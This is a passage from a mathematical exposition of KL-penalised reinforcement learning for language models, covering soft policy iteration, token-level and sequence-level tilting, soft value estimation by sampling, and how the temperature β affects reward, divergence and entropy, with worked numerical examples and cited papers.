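One could derive this result from the maximum-entropy version by adding β log π_ref(y|s) to the reward, a substitution Levine points out. But the added term is unbounded if the reference policy gives some actions arbitrarily small probabilities, so a direct proof is cleaner.

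Fix a state s and consider the penalised objective with Q_old in place of the reward. At π_old, this objective equals V_old(s). By the one-step proof, π_new maximises it, and π_old falls short of the maximum by β KL(π_old‖π_new). Therefore

E_π_new[Q_old(s, y)] − β KL(π_new‖π_ref) = V_old(s) + β KL(π_old‖π_new)

The left-hand side is the soft value of following the new policy for one step and the old policy from then on. It is at least V_old(s), because a divergence is never negative.

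The same holds at the next state, so following the new policy for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, and three steps are at least as good as two. After n steps, what remains of the old policy has weight γⁿ, which goes to zero. If γ = 1 and every episode ends, nothing of the old policy remains once the episode is over. Either way, V_new(s) ≥ V_old(s) in every state. Adding up the surpluses gives the exact gain:

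V_new(s) − V_old(s) = β E_π_new[ Σ_t γᵗ KL(π_old(·|s_t)‖π_new(·|s_t)) ]

The gain is β times the total discounted divergence between the old and new policies, measured in the states the new policy visits. It is zero only if the two policies agree in all those states.

Since the rewards have an upper limit and the penalty is never negative, the soft values can't rise forever, and they converge. At the limit the policy is the tilt of the reference by its own soft Q. Any other policy then does no better over one step, and unrolling the inequality as before shows that it does no better over the whole future. This policy is the optimum π*, with

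V*(s) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y|s) exp(Q*(s, y)/β)

The argument relied on discounting or on episodes that end. For processes that run forever without discounting, Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, show that the reference policy can ensure convergence in place of the discount factor. They assume a reference policy that mixes quickly, meaning that the starting state soon has little effect on where the system is. If the soft Q values within a state differ by at most R, the tilted policy gives every action at least exp(−R/β) times its reference probability, so it retains some of this mixing and backups converge. For R = 1, the guaranteed fraction is 37% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 0.1. A higher temperature strengthens the convergence guarantee but moves the limit further from the unpenalised optimum. In their experiments,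 a fast-mixing reference helped most in problems with severe bottlenecks, where a policy can easily get stuck in one part of the state space.

### One decision, then two

If there is only one decision, no next state contributes value, so Q_π(s, y) = r(s, y) for every policy π. Evaluation is then trivial. The first improvement step multiplies the reference by exp(r/β) and renormalises it, and a second step changes nothing. The formula for fine-tuning with complete responses as actions is therefore soft policy iteration that finishes in one round. That round solves the problem exactly in every state, which is far more than one gradient update does.

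One round is no longer enough when the model makes two decisions. Suppose it writes two tokens, and the reference chooses a or b as the first with equal probability. After a, the reference writes c with probability 0.1 and d with probability 0.9, where c earns a reward of 4 and d earns 0. After b, every continuation earns a reward of 1. Let β = 1, and suppose soft policy iteration starts from the reference.

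Under the reference policy, the expected reward is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for a and 1 for b. The first improvement assigns weight 0.5 × exp(0.4) to a and 0.5 × exp(1) to b, so the probability of a falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. The same round also improves the choice after a, where c has weight 0.1 × exp(4) = 5.46 and d has weight 0.9, so the probability of c rises from 0.10 to 0.86.

The second evaluation uses the new policy, so the soft value after a is log(5.46 + 0.9) = 1.85. This is the average reward of 3.43 minus the 1.58 nats of divergence from the reference policy needed to make c so likely. Because 1.85 is well above 1, the second improvement raises the probability of a to about 0.70, and a third round would leave the policy unchanged.

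| Policy | Probability of a | Probability of c after a | Average reward | KL from reference | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| After one round | 0.35 | 0.86 | 1.862 | 0.604 | 1.258 |
| After two rounds | 0.70 | 0.86 | 2.705 | 1.192 | 1.513 |

The soft value rises in each round, as the proof requires, even though the probability of action a initially moves in the wrong direction. The probability shifts this way because the reference policy acts badly after a, so a looks like a poor choice if we assume that this behavior will continue.

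Tilting whole sequences instead gives ac a weight of 0.05 × exp(4) = 2.73, ad a weight of 0.45, and the sequences that begin with b a combined weight of 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.36. The total is Z = 4.54, and the sequences that begin with a have 70% of it. The logarithm of Z is 1.513, the final soft value in the table.

The last decision is optimal after one round and the last two after two rounds, so a response of T tokens needs at most T rounds. It is quicker to work backwards from the end, solving each decision using the optimal values of the states that follow.

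Some methods for steering language models stop after the first round. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses two of them, CD and VAS, which multiply the reference's token probabilities by the exponential of the reference's expected reward. It gives a counterexample similar to the one above. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the other, the reference gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. As β goes to zero, CD chooses the first branch, because the reference's expected reward on the second is only 0.05, while the optimal policy takes the second branch and gets the reward of 1.

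They also argue that CD can end further from the reference than the optimal policy does. If p_L and p_R are the reference probabilities of the safe and risky branches, they give the limiting divergences as log(1/p_L) for CD and log(1/p_R) for the optimal policy. The second expression leaves out the choice of the rewarded path after the risky branch. The reference picks that path one time in twenty, so including it adds log 20, or about 3 nats. CD can still end further from the reference, but only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R.

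Zhou and colleagues compared CD with their own method, Q♯, which estimates the optimal soft values. The two methods differed more in divergence from the reference than in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the language model Llama 3 8B answered 69.1% correctly without steering, 77.8% with CD and 78.4% with Q♯. The divergence was 6.39 for CD and 2.65 for Q♯. On harder competition problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.9% to 45.3% with CD and 46.7% with Q♯, and the divergence was 26.8 for CD and 8.69 for Q♯. CD as they describe it also learns from a fixed dataset with a squared-error loss, so the choice of value function may not account for the whole gap.

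A calculation with the paper's setting of β = 0.1 suggests why CD moves so far. Suppose the reference would solve a problem 90% of the time after one token and 80% of the time after another. The choice matters little here, so the optimal tilt multiplies the odds of the better token by only about 1.12, whereas CD multiplies them by e, or about 2.72. If the chances of success are instead 2% and 1%, the choice matters much more, and the optimal tilt doubles the odds, but CD raises them by only about a tenth.

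One round can still be enough if the reference already behaves well after its first choice. Zhou and colleagues also tried a path-finding puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central node, and a pretrained model picks a path at random but then follows it reliably. The reference succeeds if its first node is correct and fails otherwise, so its values rank the first tokens correctly. CD did about as well as Q♯, which was close to perfect. REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, did no better than picking a path at random.

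### From tokens to whole responses

In the example, the token-level solution agreed with the tilt of whole sequences. This always happens when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. Write s_t for the state before token y_t. The optimal policy is

π*(y_t|s_t) = π_ref(y_t|s_t) exp( (Q*(s_t, y_t) − V*(s_t))/β )

because β log Z(s_t) is V*(s_t). With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, Q*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}). Substitute this and multiply the probabilities of all T tokens:

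π*(y₁…y_T) = π_ref(y₁…y_T) exp( Σ_t [r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)] / β )

In the sum, every intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so all that remains is the total reward R minus V*(s₁), the soft value of the prompt:

π*(y₁…y_T) = π_ref(y₁…y_T) exp(R/β) / Z, with β log Z = V*(s₁)

This works only if the tilts use soft values. When the only reward comes at the end, tilting each token by its immediate reward would leave the first token in the example at 50:50.

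The result also fails with discounting, because V*(s_{t+1}) is then multiplied by γ and the terms no longer cancel. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that arrive with the second token, the probability of a is 0.68 under soft policy iteration, but 0.65 if we tilt whole sequences by discounted reward.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use the token-level formula to reinterpret direct preference optimisation. The original derivation treated the response as one action, for which Q* and r are the same, and this is not true of single tokens. For tokens, they show that

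β log (π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

The left-hand side is easy to compute from the two models, and it measures how much a token changes the prospects of the response. In the example, token a contributes 0.34 and token c after it contributes 2.15, so c gets most of the credit for the reward of 4. Writing d instead of c contributes −1.85. A model trained only on comparisons of whole responses can therefore assign credit to individual tokens.

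Rafailov and colleagues also conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is correct but weaker than it sounds, because any policy that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the reference is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). They concede that this reward may not be well behaved. A policy also doesn't determine its token rewards uniquely, because adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ that is zero at the end of a response, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

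*Soft Policy Optimization* trains a policy using the same relation. It estimates the change in soft value at each token as β times the token's log-ratio, and adds these changes to an estimate of the prompt's soft value. The resulting values are consistent with one another by construction, so training only has to make the value after the last token match the reward. The method needs no separate value network and can learn from responses sampled from another policy.

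### Random transitions

The equivalence fails when the next state depends on luck. Tilting whole trajectories multiplies the probability of each possible history by the exponential of its reward, and that probability includes the environment's random events as well as the policy's choices. Lucky histories gain weight along with skilful ones. Levine derives the consequence for Q, which in the notation used here is

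Q(s, y) = r(s, y) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]

The correct backup replaces the second term with the plain average E[V(s′)]. The exponential average is never smaller than the plain one, and a rare next state with a very high value can dominate it. Levine describes the resulting policies as optimistic and risk-seeking.

The two-decision example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a lottery now decides between c and d, with all the numbers unchanged, so that the policy controls only the first token. Choosing a is then worth 0.4, and the policy can't raise that value. The optimal probability of a is 0.35, with a soft value of 0.744, and one round of soft policy iteration finds it. Tilting whole trajectories gives 0.70 again, since the arithmetic is the same as before. But in the tilted distribution the lottery pays out 86% of the time, when the real chance is still 10%. At the real odds, choosing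 a 70% of the time gives an average reward of 0.580 and a soft value of 0.497, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. This variational method finds the trajectory distribution closest to the tilted one, among those a policy can produce. The solution is the ordinary soft backup, so soft policy iteration is correct for random transitions. Tilting complete trajectories gives the wrong answer when transitions are random. It also fails with discounting, which Levine interprets as adding a random chance of stopping that the policy can't influence.

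A language model has deterministic transitions if it only writes text, but not if it queries a search engine or talks to a user. In those cases, weighting transcripts by the exponential of their reward favours those in which the search results or the user happened to be helpful. Noisy scores cause the same problem even for a single response. If a judge gives varying scores to the same text, the tilt should use the average score, but reweighting each sampled response by a single score favours responses that happened to score above their average.

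### Linearly solvable control

Reweighting the random events is right in the class of control problems that Todorov introduced, because the controller sets the next-state probabilities itself and incurs a penalty for departing from the passive (uncontrolled) dynamics. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without this penalty the controller would jump to the state with the highest reward. Because the controller sets the probabilities, it can achieve a tilted trajectory distribution that makes favourable transitions more likely, and the tilt already accounts for the penalty.

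These problems are linearly solvable because of a change of variable. *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) defines the desirability of a state as the exponential of minus its expected future cost. In the notation used here, that is z(s) = exp(V*(s)/β). If the reward depends only on the current state and p denotes the passive dynamics, the equation for the optimal value becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

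The equation no longer contains a logarithm or a maximisation, and it is linear in z. We can therefore solve it for all states at once with standard linear algebra, without alternating between evaluation and improvement. The optimal controller moves to s′ with probability proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′), which is the reference probability weighted by the desirability of s′.

Writing text belongs to this class because choosing a token is the same as choosing the next state, which is the text so far plus that token, and the reference model serves as the passive dynamics. In the two-decision example, the desirabilities are exp(4) = 54.6 after ac and 1 after ad, so the desirability of a is 0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 6.36. The desirability of b is exp(1) = 2.72. The average of the two is 4.54, which is Z. A real language model has too many possible texts for the equations to be written down or solved,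 so linearity helps in another way.

### Estimating soft values by sampling

Unrolling the linear equation to the end of the response gives

V*(s) = β log E_π_ref[ exp(R/β) | s ]

where R is the reward still to come from state s. The average is over continuations that the reference writes. One can therefore estimate the optimal soft value of a partial response without knowing the optimal policy, just by letting the reference finish the response many times. Zhou and colleagues attribute this result to several earlier papers and build Q♯ on it.

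Their procedure lets the current steered model write part of a response, switches to the reference at a random point, and records the final reward. A small network learns to predict the distribution of that reward from the partial text. They compute soft values from the predicted distribution, use these to tilt the reference's next-token probabilities, and repeat with the newly steered model. Unlike in soft policy iteration, the repetition serves only to make the predictions accurate for the kinds of text that the steered model writes. The quantity that the network has to predict stays the same throughout, whereas in methods such as PPO it shifts with every policy update. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

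Because the predicted distribution doesn't depend on β, one trained network works at any temperature. The network can also be much smaller than the model it steers. A 1-billion-parameter network raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on competition mathematics from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%.

Sampling works poorly when good continuations are rare. In the two-decision example, ten reference continuations after a have a 35% chance of containing no c. The estimated soft value of a would then be 0 instead of 1.85, and the tilt would lower the probability of a to 0.27. Zhou and colleagues prove that Q♯ converges to the optimal policy if its network can represent the true reward distribution. Their bound grows with the ratio of the standard deviation of exp(R/β) to its mean. This ratio can be very large when β is small and the reference rarely succeeds.

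## What the temperature does to reward, distance and spread

A small β makes soft values hard to estimate by sampling, but as β falls, the tilted policy's expected reward rises, along with its KL divergence from the reference. The policy's entropy may rise or fall. Under a KL penalty, a high temperature keeps the policy close to the reference, which may be wide or narrow. In maximum-entropy learning the reference is uniform, so a high temperature always means a widely spread policy.

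### How fast reward and divergence rise

The formulas are simplest in terms of the inverse temperature λ = 1/β. The log-probability of a response under the tilted policy is

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + λ r(y) − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the expected reward E_π*[r], because differentiating Z multiplies each term of its sum by r(y). So log π*(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E_π*[r]. Responses that score above the current average gain probability, and responses below it lose some. If f is any fixed property of a response, its average therefore changes at the rate

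d E_π*[f] / dλ = E_π*[ f(y) (r(y) − E_π*[r]) ] = Cov_π*(f, r)

Choosing f = r gives the rate for the expected reward:

d E_π*[r] / dλ = Var_π*(r)

The divergence is the average of log (π*/π_ref), which equals λ E_π*[r] − log Z. In its derivative, E_π*[r] appears once with each sign and cancels, which leaves

d KL(π*‖π_ref) / dλ = λ Var_π*(r)

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* gives this second formula for language models, and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves it for robot policies. Neither rate can be negative, so reward and divergence both rise with λ until every response that still has probability has the same reward.

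The covariance formula also applies to properties that nobody meant to reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version for the whole change between the reference and the tilted policy:

E_π*[f] − E_π_ref[f] = Cov_π_ref(f, exp(λr)) / Z

For example, if longer answers tend to score higher under the reference, a slight tilt makes answers longer. At low temperatures, exp(λr) is large only for the best responses, so answers can get shorter instead if those few are short.

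Near the reference, the variance is close to its value V under the reference, so integrating the two rates gives a reward gain of about λV and a divergence of about λ²V/2. In the example with responses A to D, V is 0.49. At β = 5, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.0098 nats, compared with the true value of 0.0109. At β = 1, it gives 0.245, compared with 0.38, because the rare, high-scoring responses have become more common and raised the variance to 0.86.

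A single β therefore moves the model by different amounts on different prompts. The divergence is roughly V/(2β²), so doubling the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards makes the divergence about four times as large. If a prompt's responses all score nearly the same, the model hardly moves on that prompt and is also slow to train on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the penalised objective becomes small when the penalised score varies little across the current policy's responses. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the penalised score is just the reward, which barely varies on such a prompt.

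### The trade-off between reward and divergence

Dividing the first rate by the second removes the variance:

d E_π*[r] / d KL = 1/λ = β

If we plot expected reward against divergence for every temperature, the slope of the curve at each point is the β that produced it. One more nat of divergence therefore raises expected reward by about β. The curve is vertical at the reference, where β is infinite, and flattens as the policy moves away. In the example, moving from the reference to β = 5 raises expected reward by an average of 9.7 per nat. The average gain is 0.67 per nat from β = 1 to 0.5, and 0.34 from 0.5 to 0.2.

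Combining the two approximations gives the shape of the curve near the reference:

reward gain ≈ √(2V × KL)

If the rewards have a Gaussian distribution under the reference, the variance is the same at every temperature and this relation is exact at any distance. Bai and colleagues observed the same form during training, with average reward rising roughly as the square root of the divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley said an explanation for this was missing, and the variance formulas supply at least part of one. However, the formulas describe the best policy at each temperature, and a partly trained network may not be close to any of these policies.

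*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) points out that no policy lies above the curve. A policy that lies only slightly below it must be nearly the same as a tilted policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* draws this conclusion for any alignment method with a comparable trade-off. It also follows from the Pythagorean identity: a policy's excess divergence at a given reward equals its divergence from the tilted policy with that reward. In the example, best-of-16 exceeds the minimum divergence by 0.17 nats, so it is 0.17 nats from the tilted policy at β ≈ 0.53. Best-of-16 gets a reward of 1.96, and the best attainable with the same 1.64 nats is 2.05.

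Real updates do much worse than the curve because they rely on a few samples. Suppose an update changes each response's log-probability by a small amount u(y). To a first approximation, the reward rises by the covariance of r and u, and the divergence is half the variance of u. The gain is then ρ√(2V × KL), where ρ is the correlation between r and u. Tilting makes u linear in r, so ρ is 1. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, measured a closely related quantity for updates estimated from 16 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems. In all three language models tested, it was about a ninth as large on 48 fresh responses to the same problems as on the 16 responses behind the update. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from fitting those 16 responses, but the updates did carry some information about which responses were better, since the quantity on fresh responses was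 still at least 2.6 times the threshold for chance.

### Entropy rises before it falls

The table shows the four responses under the reference policy and as β decreases to 0.2. The last column gives the entropy for the same rewards when the reference is uniform, as in maximum-entropy learning.

| β | Expected reward | Reward variance | KL from reference | Entropy | Entropy, uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
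| ∞ (reference) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.011 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.73 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 4.25 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

As β goes to zero, D's probability approaches one, the divergence approaches log 100 = 4.61 nats, and the entropy approaches zero. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives the same limit for image generators whose reward has a single highest point. If several points tied for the highest reward, they would share the probability.

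On the way there, the entropy first rises to a peak of about 1.32 nats near β = 0.77, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four responses, and then falls. Near β = 0.37 it is back at 0.93, the entropy of the reference. This policy is as concentrated as the reference but on different responses, with 57% on D and 1% on A, and its distance from the reference is 2.6 nats. Monitoring only the entropy would not distinguish the two policies.

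The rate at which entropy changes explains the pattern. Entropy is −E_π*[log π*], and applying the covariance formula to it gives

dH/dλ = −Cov_π*(log π_ref, r) − λ Var_π*(r)

The second term always lowers the entropy, but it is zero at the reference and grows from there. The effect of the first term depends on whether the responses with higher rewards are more or less common under the reference. In the example they are less common, so the covariance at the reference is −0.46, and a slight tilt spreads probability from A to the others. If the rewards were reversed, so that A earned 3 and D earned 0, the more common responses would earn more. The entropy would then fall from the start, reaching 0.52 at β = 1.

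With a uniform reference, log π_ref is constant and its covariance with the reward is zero. Only the second term remains, so the entropy falls steadily as the temperature falls. In this case, Haarnoja and colleagues correctly describe the temperature as controlling how random the best policy is. The description doesn't carry over to a language model with a KL penalty. If the reference model opens nearly every story in the same way, and the reward is slightly higher for rarer openings, raising β makes the common opening more frequent and the stories less varied.

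The KL penalty, which papers on fine-tuning often credit with preserving diversity, can keep only the variety that the reference has. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) calls the penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus, although the penalty also favours responses that are probable under the reference. A policy can give every response some probability and still concentrate on one, as at β = 0.2 in the example, where D has 94% of the probability and the other three responses share the rest. This weakens the paper's argument that the penalty rules out collapse because the best policy gives every action some probability if the reference does. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) makes a more careful claim, based on models that learn to find paths through a network. Without a KL penalty, the variety of paths declined throughout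 training. The penalty preserved some of the base model's variety but lowered training accuracy, and preserving that variety helped only when the base model was already reasonably capable.

### Gaussian references

In one continuous case the temperature has no effect on spread at all. Let the reference be a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and let the reward be linear, r(y) = cy. The logarithm of the tilted density is, up to a constant,

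−(y − m)²/(2s²) + cy/β

Completing the square turns this into −(y − m − cs²/β)²/(2s²) plus another constant, so the tilted policy is a Gaussian with mean m + cs²/β and the same variance s². Lowering the temperature shifts the policy towards higher rewards without changing its width. The divergence is c²s²/(2β²), which grows without limit as β approaches zero, while the entropy stays constant because the two terms in its rate of change cancel. Without a reference, the same reward would have no best policy, because the entropy-regularised objective has no maximum on an unbounded line.

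A reward with a peak does narrow the distribution. For r(y) = −(y − z)², which penalises the squared distance from a target z, the reciprocals of the variances add:

1/variance = 1/s² + 2/β

With s² = 1 and β = 20, the KL-penalised policy has a variance of 0.91, while the maximum-entropy policy for the same reward has a variance of β/2, or 10. Raising the temperature widens the maximum-entropy policy without limit, but the KL-penalised policy never becomes wider than the reference.

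*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to a reference made of several Gaussian clusters. Narrow clusters stay near their original positions, while wide ones shrink and drift towards the target, with the crossover at β = 2s². Wang then fine-tuned generators of the shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, and looked for the lowest β at which they still covered the molecule's different states. This β was 0.224 for one type of reference and 0.00316 for another, a ratio of 71, whereas the exact optimum predicted a ratio of 0.69. Wang attributes nearly all of the discrepancy to the limits of the trained network and the optimisation. The paper is a single-author preprint and the networks were small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using the formula to choose a safe temperature.

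A policy's outputs can also become less varied while its entropy stays constant. Flow-based image generators start from noise and refine it in many steps, each of which adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size. Fine-tuning changes the mean of each step but not the size of the noise. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) shows that the policy's entropy therefore stays constant throughout training, even as the finished images become more alike. An entropy bonus can't prevent this, because it rewards the randomness of each step, which is fixed, and not the variety of the finished images.

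### Three settings that people call temperature

Two settings besides β also act like temperatures. The sampling temperature T divides the network's raw scores, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before renormalising. The other is an exponent on the reference policy in the training target, which flattens or sharpens the reference before the reward reweights it.

An exponent appears whenever developers combine a KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Let τ be the coefficient on the bonus:

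E_π[r] + τ H(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Replace −KL with H(π) + E_π[log π_ref] and collect terms:

E_π[r + β log π_ref] + (β + τ) H(π)

This is a maximum-entropy objective with temperature β + τ and reward r + β log π_ref, so its best policy is the normalised exponential

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+τ)) exp( r(y)/(β+τ) )

Wang and colleagues prove an equivalent result by adding the reference's log-probability to the reward. The exponent on the reference is 1 without the entropy bonus (τ = 0), which gives the ordinary tilted policy, and 0 without the penalty (β = 0), which removes the reference. A negative τ smaller in magnitude than β penalises entropy and raises the exponent above 1.

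The next table starts from the tilted policy at β = 1 and changes one setting at a time. Each response is treated as a single choice, so the sampling temperature acts on whole responses.

| Setting | Proportional to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | π_ref exp(r) | 0.263 | 0.357 | 0.292 | 0.088 |
| β = 0.5 | π_ref exp(2r) | 0.051 | 0.188 | 0.418 | 0.343 |
| β = 1, sampling temperature 0.5 | π_ref² exp(2r) | 0.239 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.027 |
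| β = 1, exponent 0.5 on the reference | π_ref^½ exp(r) | 0.119 | 0.229 | 0.342 | 0.310 |

Halving β makes the best response, D, almost four times as likely, while halving the sampling temperature makes it less than a third as likely. Both changes double the effect of the reward, but halving the sampling temperature also squares the reference probabilities, which lowers D's probability more than the stronger reward effect raises it. The last row combines a KL penalty of 0.5 with an entropy bonus of 0.5. Adding the bonus to the KL penalty raises the entropy from 1.20 to 1.32 and lowers the expected reward from 2.05 to 1.84.

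An entropy bonus is harder to use when there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. For example, a reference might divide 99% of its probability equally among 10 sensible next tokens and the remaining 1% equally among 50,000 nonsensical ones. If all the tokens have the same reward, an exponent of 0.9 raises the chance of nonsense to about 4%, an exponent of 0.8 raises it to 12%, and an exponent of 0.5 raises it to 88%. Even a 4% per-token error rate would ruin a long response, so the useful range of τ is narrow.

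Experience with reasoning models is at least consistent with this. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) cites Cui and colleagues' finding that a small entropy coefficient stabilised the entropy without beating the baseline, while a large one made the entropy explode. In the paper's own pilot runs with an entropy term, the entropy collapsed after about 70 steps, which the static formula can't explain. The paper's method puts diversity into the reward instead.

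### Sharpening tokens and sharpening sequences

The sampling temperature normally acts on one token at a time, which gives different results from sharpening the distribution over whole sequences. Suppose a model begins with token a 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with token b and then chooses equally among ten endings. The most likely sequence begins with a and has a probability of 40%, since each sequence that begins with b has a probability of only 6%.

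Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares and renormalises the token probabilities, so the probability of a is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole sequences gives 0.16 for the one that begins with a and 0.0036 for each of the other ten, so the probability of a is 0.16/0.196, or 82%. The token-level procedure lowers the probability of the most likely sequence because it can't account for how much the probability divides among later tokens.

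Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact size of the gap. They measure the spread of the possible endings after each token with the Rényi entropy of order α, H_α(q) = log(Σ q^α)/(1 − α), where α is the exponent. For k equally likely endings it is log k. The odds of a against b under sequence-level sharpening equal the odds under token-level sharpening multiplied by

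exp( (α − 1) (H_α(endings after b) − H_α(endings after a)) )

In the example, α is 2. The endings after b have entropy log 10 and those after a have entropy zero, so the factor is 10, which raises the odds from 0.44 to 4.4.

Tomihari and Sato also show that sequence-level sharpening is a case of KL-penalised training. If the reward is the reference's own log-probability, log π_ref(y), the tilted policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1+1/β). Lowering the sampling temperature does not generally produce this policy, because it tilts each token by its immediate reward and ignores the soft value of what follows. They argue that low-compute token-by-token rules can't in general reproduce the sequence-level distribution, because such rules lack information about how the sequence will end, so they train a model on samples from that distribution instead. As the general formula suggests, the effect on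 accuracy depends on a covariance, and sharpening helps to the extent that the model's more probable answers are also the correct ones.

### Setting β

The simplest method is to fix β before training, but a value of β is meaningful only relative to the reward's scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have variance 1 and used β = 0.1 for news summaries. If the rewards for each prompt were Gaussian with that variance, the best policy would be 50 nats from the reference, and its average reward would be 10 standard deviations above the reference's. Few responses that good are likely to exist, and training may stop long before it reaches that policy. Under the same assumption, their 10-nat target for the fiction tasks corresponds to β ≈ 0.22.

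With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The 2025 experiments with Q♯ set β at 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000, while the measurements in *BRAT* used β = 1, which multiplies them by 2.7.

The training method may change the reward scale even when rewards are pass-or-fail. GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, compares a group of responses to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. According to the comparison of methods in *BRAT*, GRPO also uses a positive KL coefficient. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the division widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2.83. With four correct answers, the gap becomes 1.87. The same nominal β therefore restrains the policy less on the harder prompt. Several newer objectives in that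 comparison, including Dr.GRPO, SAPO and BRAT itself, have no penalty towards a fixed reference and so have no β. They rely on the reward signal and on limits to how far each update moves the policy from the one that generated the samples.

Developers can also set a limit on the divergence, rather than fixing β, and maximise reward within it. β is then the multiplier at which the best policy's divergence equals the limit. Because the divergence never falls as β decreases, a simple search finds the right value. In the four-response example, a limit of 1 nat gives β ≈ 0.645 and an expected reward of 1.69. Any limit above 4.61 nats has no effect, since the policy that always answers D stays within it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar let the limit grow in proportion to the response's length, which keeps the average divergence per token constant. If the limit applies to the average over many prompts,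 the best policy uses the same β for all of them. Otherwise an extra nat would add more reward on one prompt than on another, and shifting some divergence to that prompt would raise the total reward.

The right value of the multiplier β isn't known in advance, so an algorithm has to adjust it during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their fiction tasks. A controller of this kind compares the measured divergence with the target after each batch, raising β if the divergence is too large and lowering it if it is too small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) credits Ziegler and colleagues with the method and describes it as common.

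Dong and colleagues use a divergence budget for robot policies that generate each action in many small steps, because a low fixed temperature magnifies errors in the estimated values, while a high one allows little improvement even when the estimates are good. They limit the divergence over the whole sequence of steps, which is never less than the divergence of the final action, and adjust the multiplier to stay within the limit. On one robot task, the success rate of methods with a fixed temperature fell from over 80% to nearly zero, while that of their method remained stable. Across 50 other tasks, their method succeeded 68% of the time after training on recorded data, compared with 46% for the strongest alternative. The best budget still varied with the task, so developers still have to choose a number, although a budget is easier to interpret than a temperature.

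Soft actor-critic also has a controller for the temperature, but it targets entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that no fixed temperature suits a whole training run, because the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves. They require the policy's average entropy to stay above a chosen level and use the temperature as the multiplier for this constraint. The temperature rises when the entropy is below that level and falls when it is above. Because the constraint is on the average over states, the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. In simulated control tasks, automatic adjustment worked about as well as tuning the temperature separately for each task.

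*Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual target entropy as minus the number of action dimensions. The target can be negative because a continuous distribution has negative entropy when it is narrow enough. In one dimension, a uniform distribution of width 0.37 has an entropy of about −1. Zhan, Wang and colleagues object that changing the temperature also changes the soft values the network is learning, so they learn separate values for reward and entropy. They also say that the standard method imposes the same entropy on every state. This overstates the problem, because the original constraint applies to an average over states. Their alternative sets a budget for the entropy of the whole trajectory. On a simulated humanoid, it achieved an average return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm it builds on. But they still did some tuning by hand, setting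 a much tighter budget for two of the eight tasks, in which robots easily fall over.

An entropy controller can fail if someone transfers it to a KL penalty without changing the reference. Suppose the target entropy in the four-response example is 1.20. Two temperatures meet it, β = 0.5 and β ≈ 1.56, with divergences of 1.64 and 0.14 nats. If training starts at β = 5, the entropy is 1.02, below the target, so the controller raises β. That moves the policy closer to the reference and lowers the entropy further, so the controller keeps raising β until the reward has no influence. A controller that targets the divergence doesn't have this problem, because raising β always brings the best policy closer to the reference.

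## Repeated reweighting and references that move

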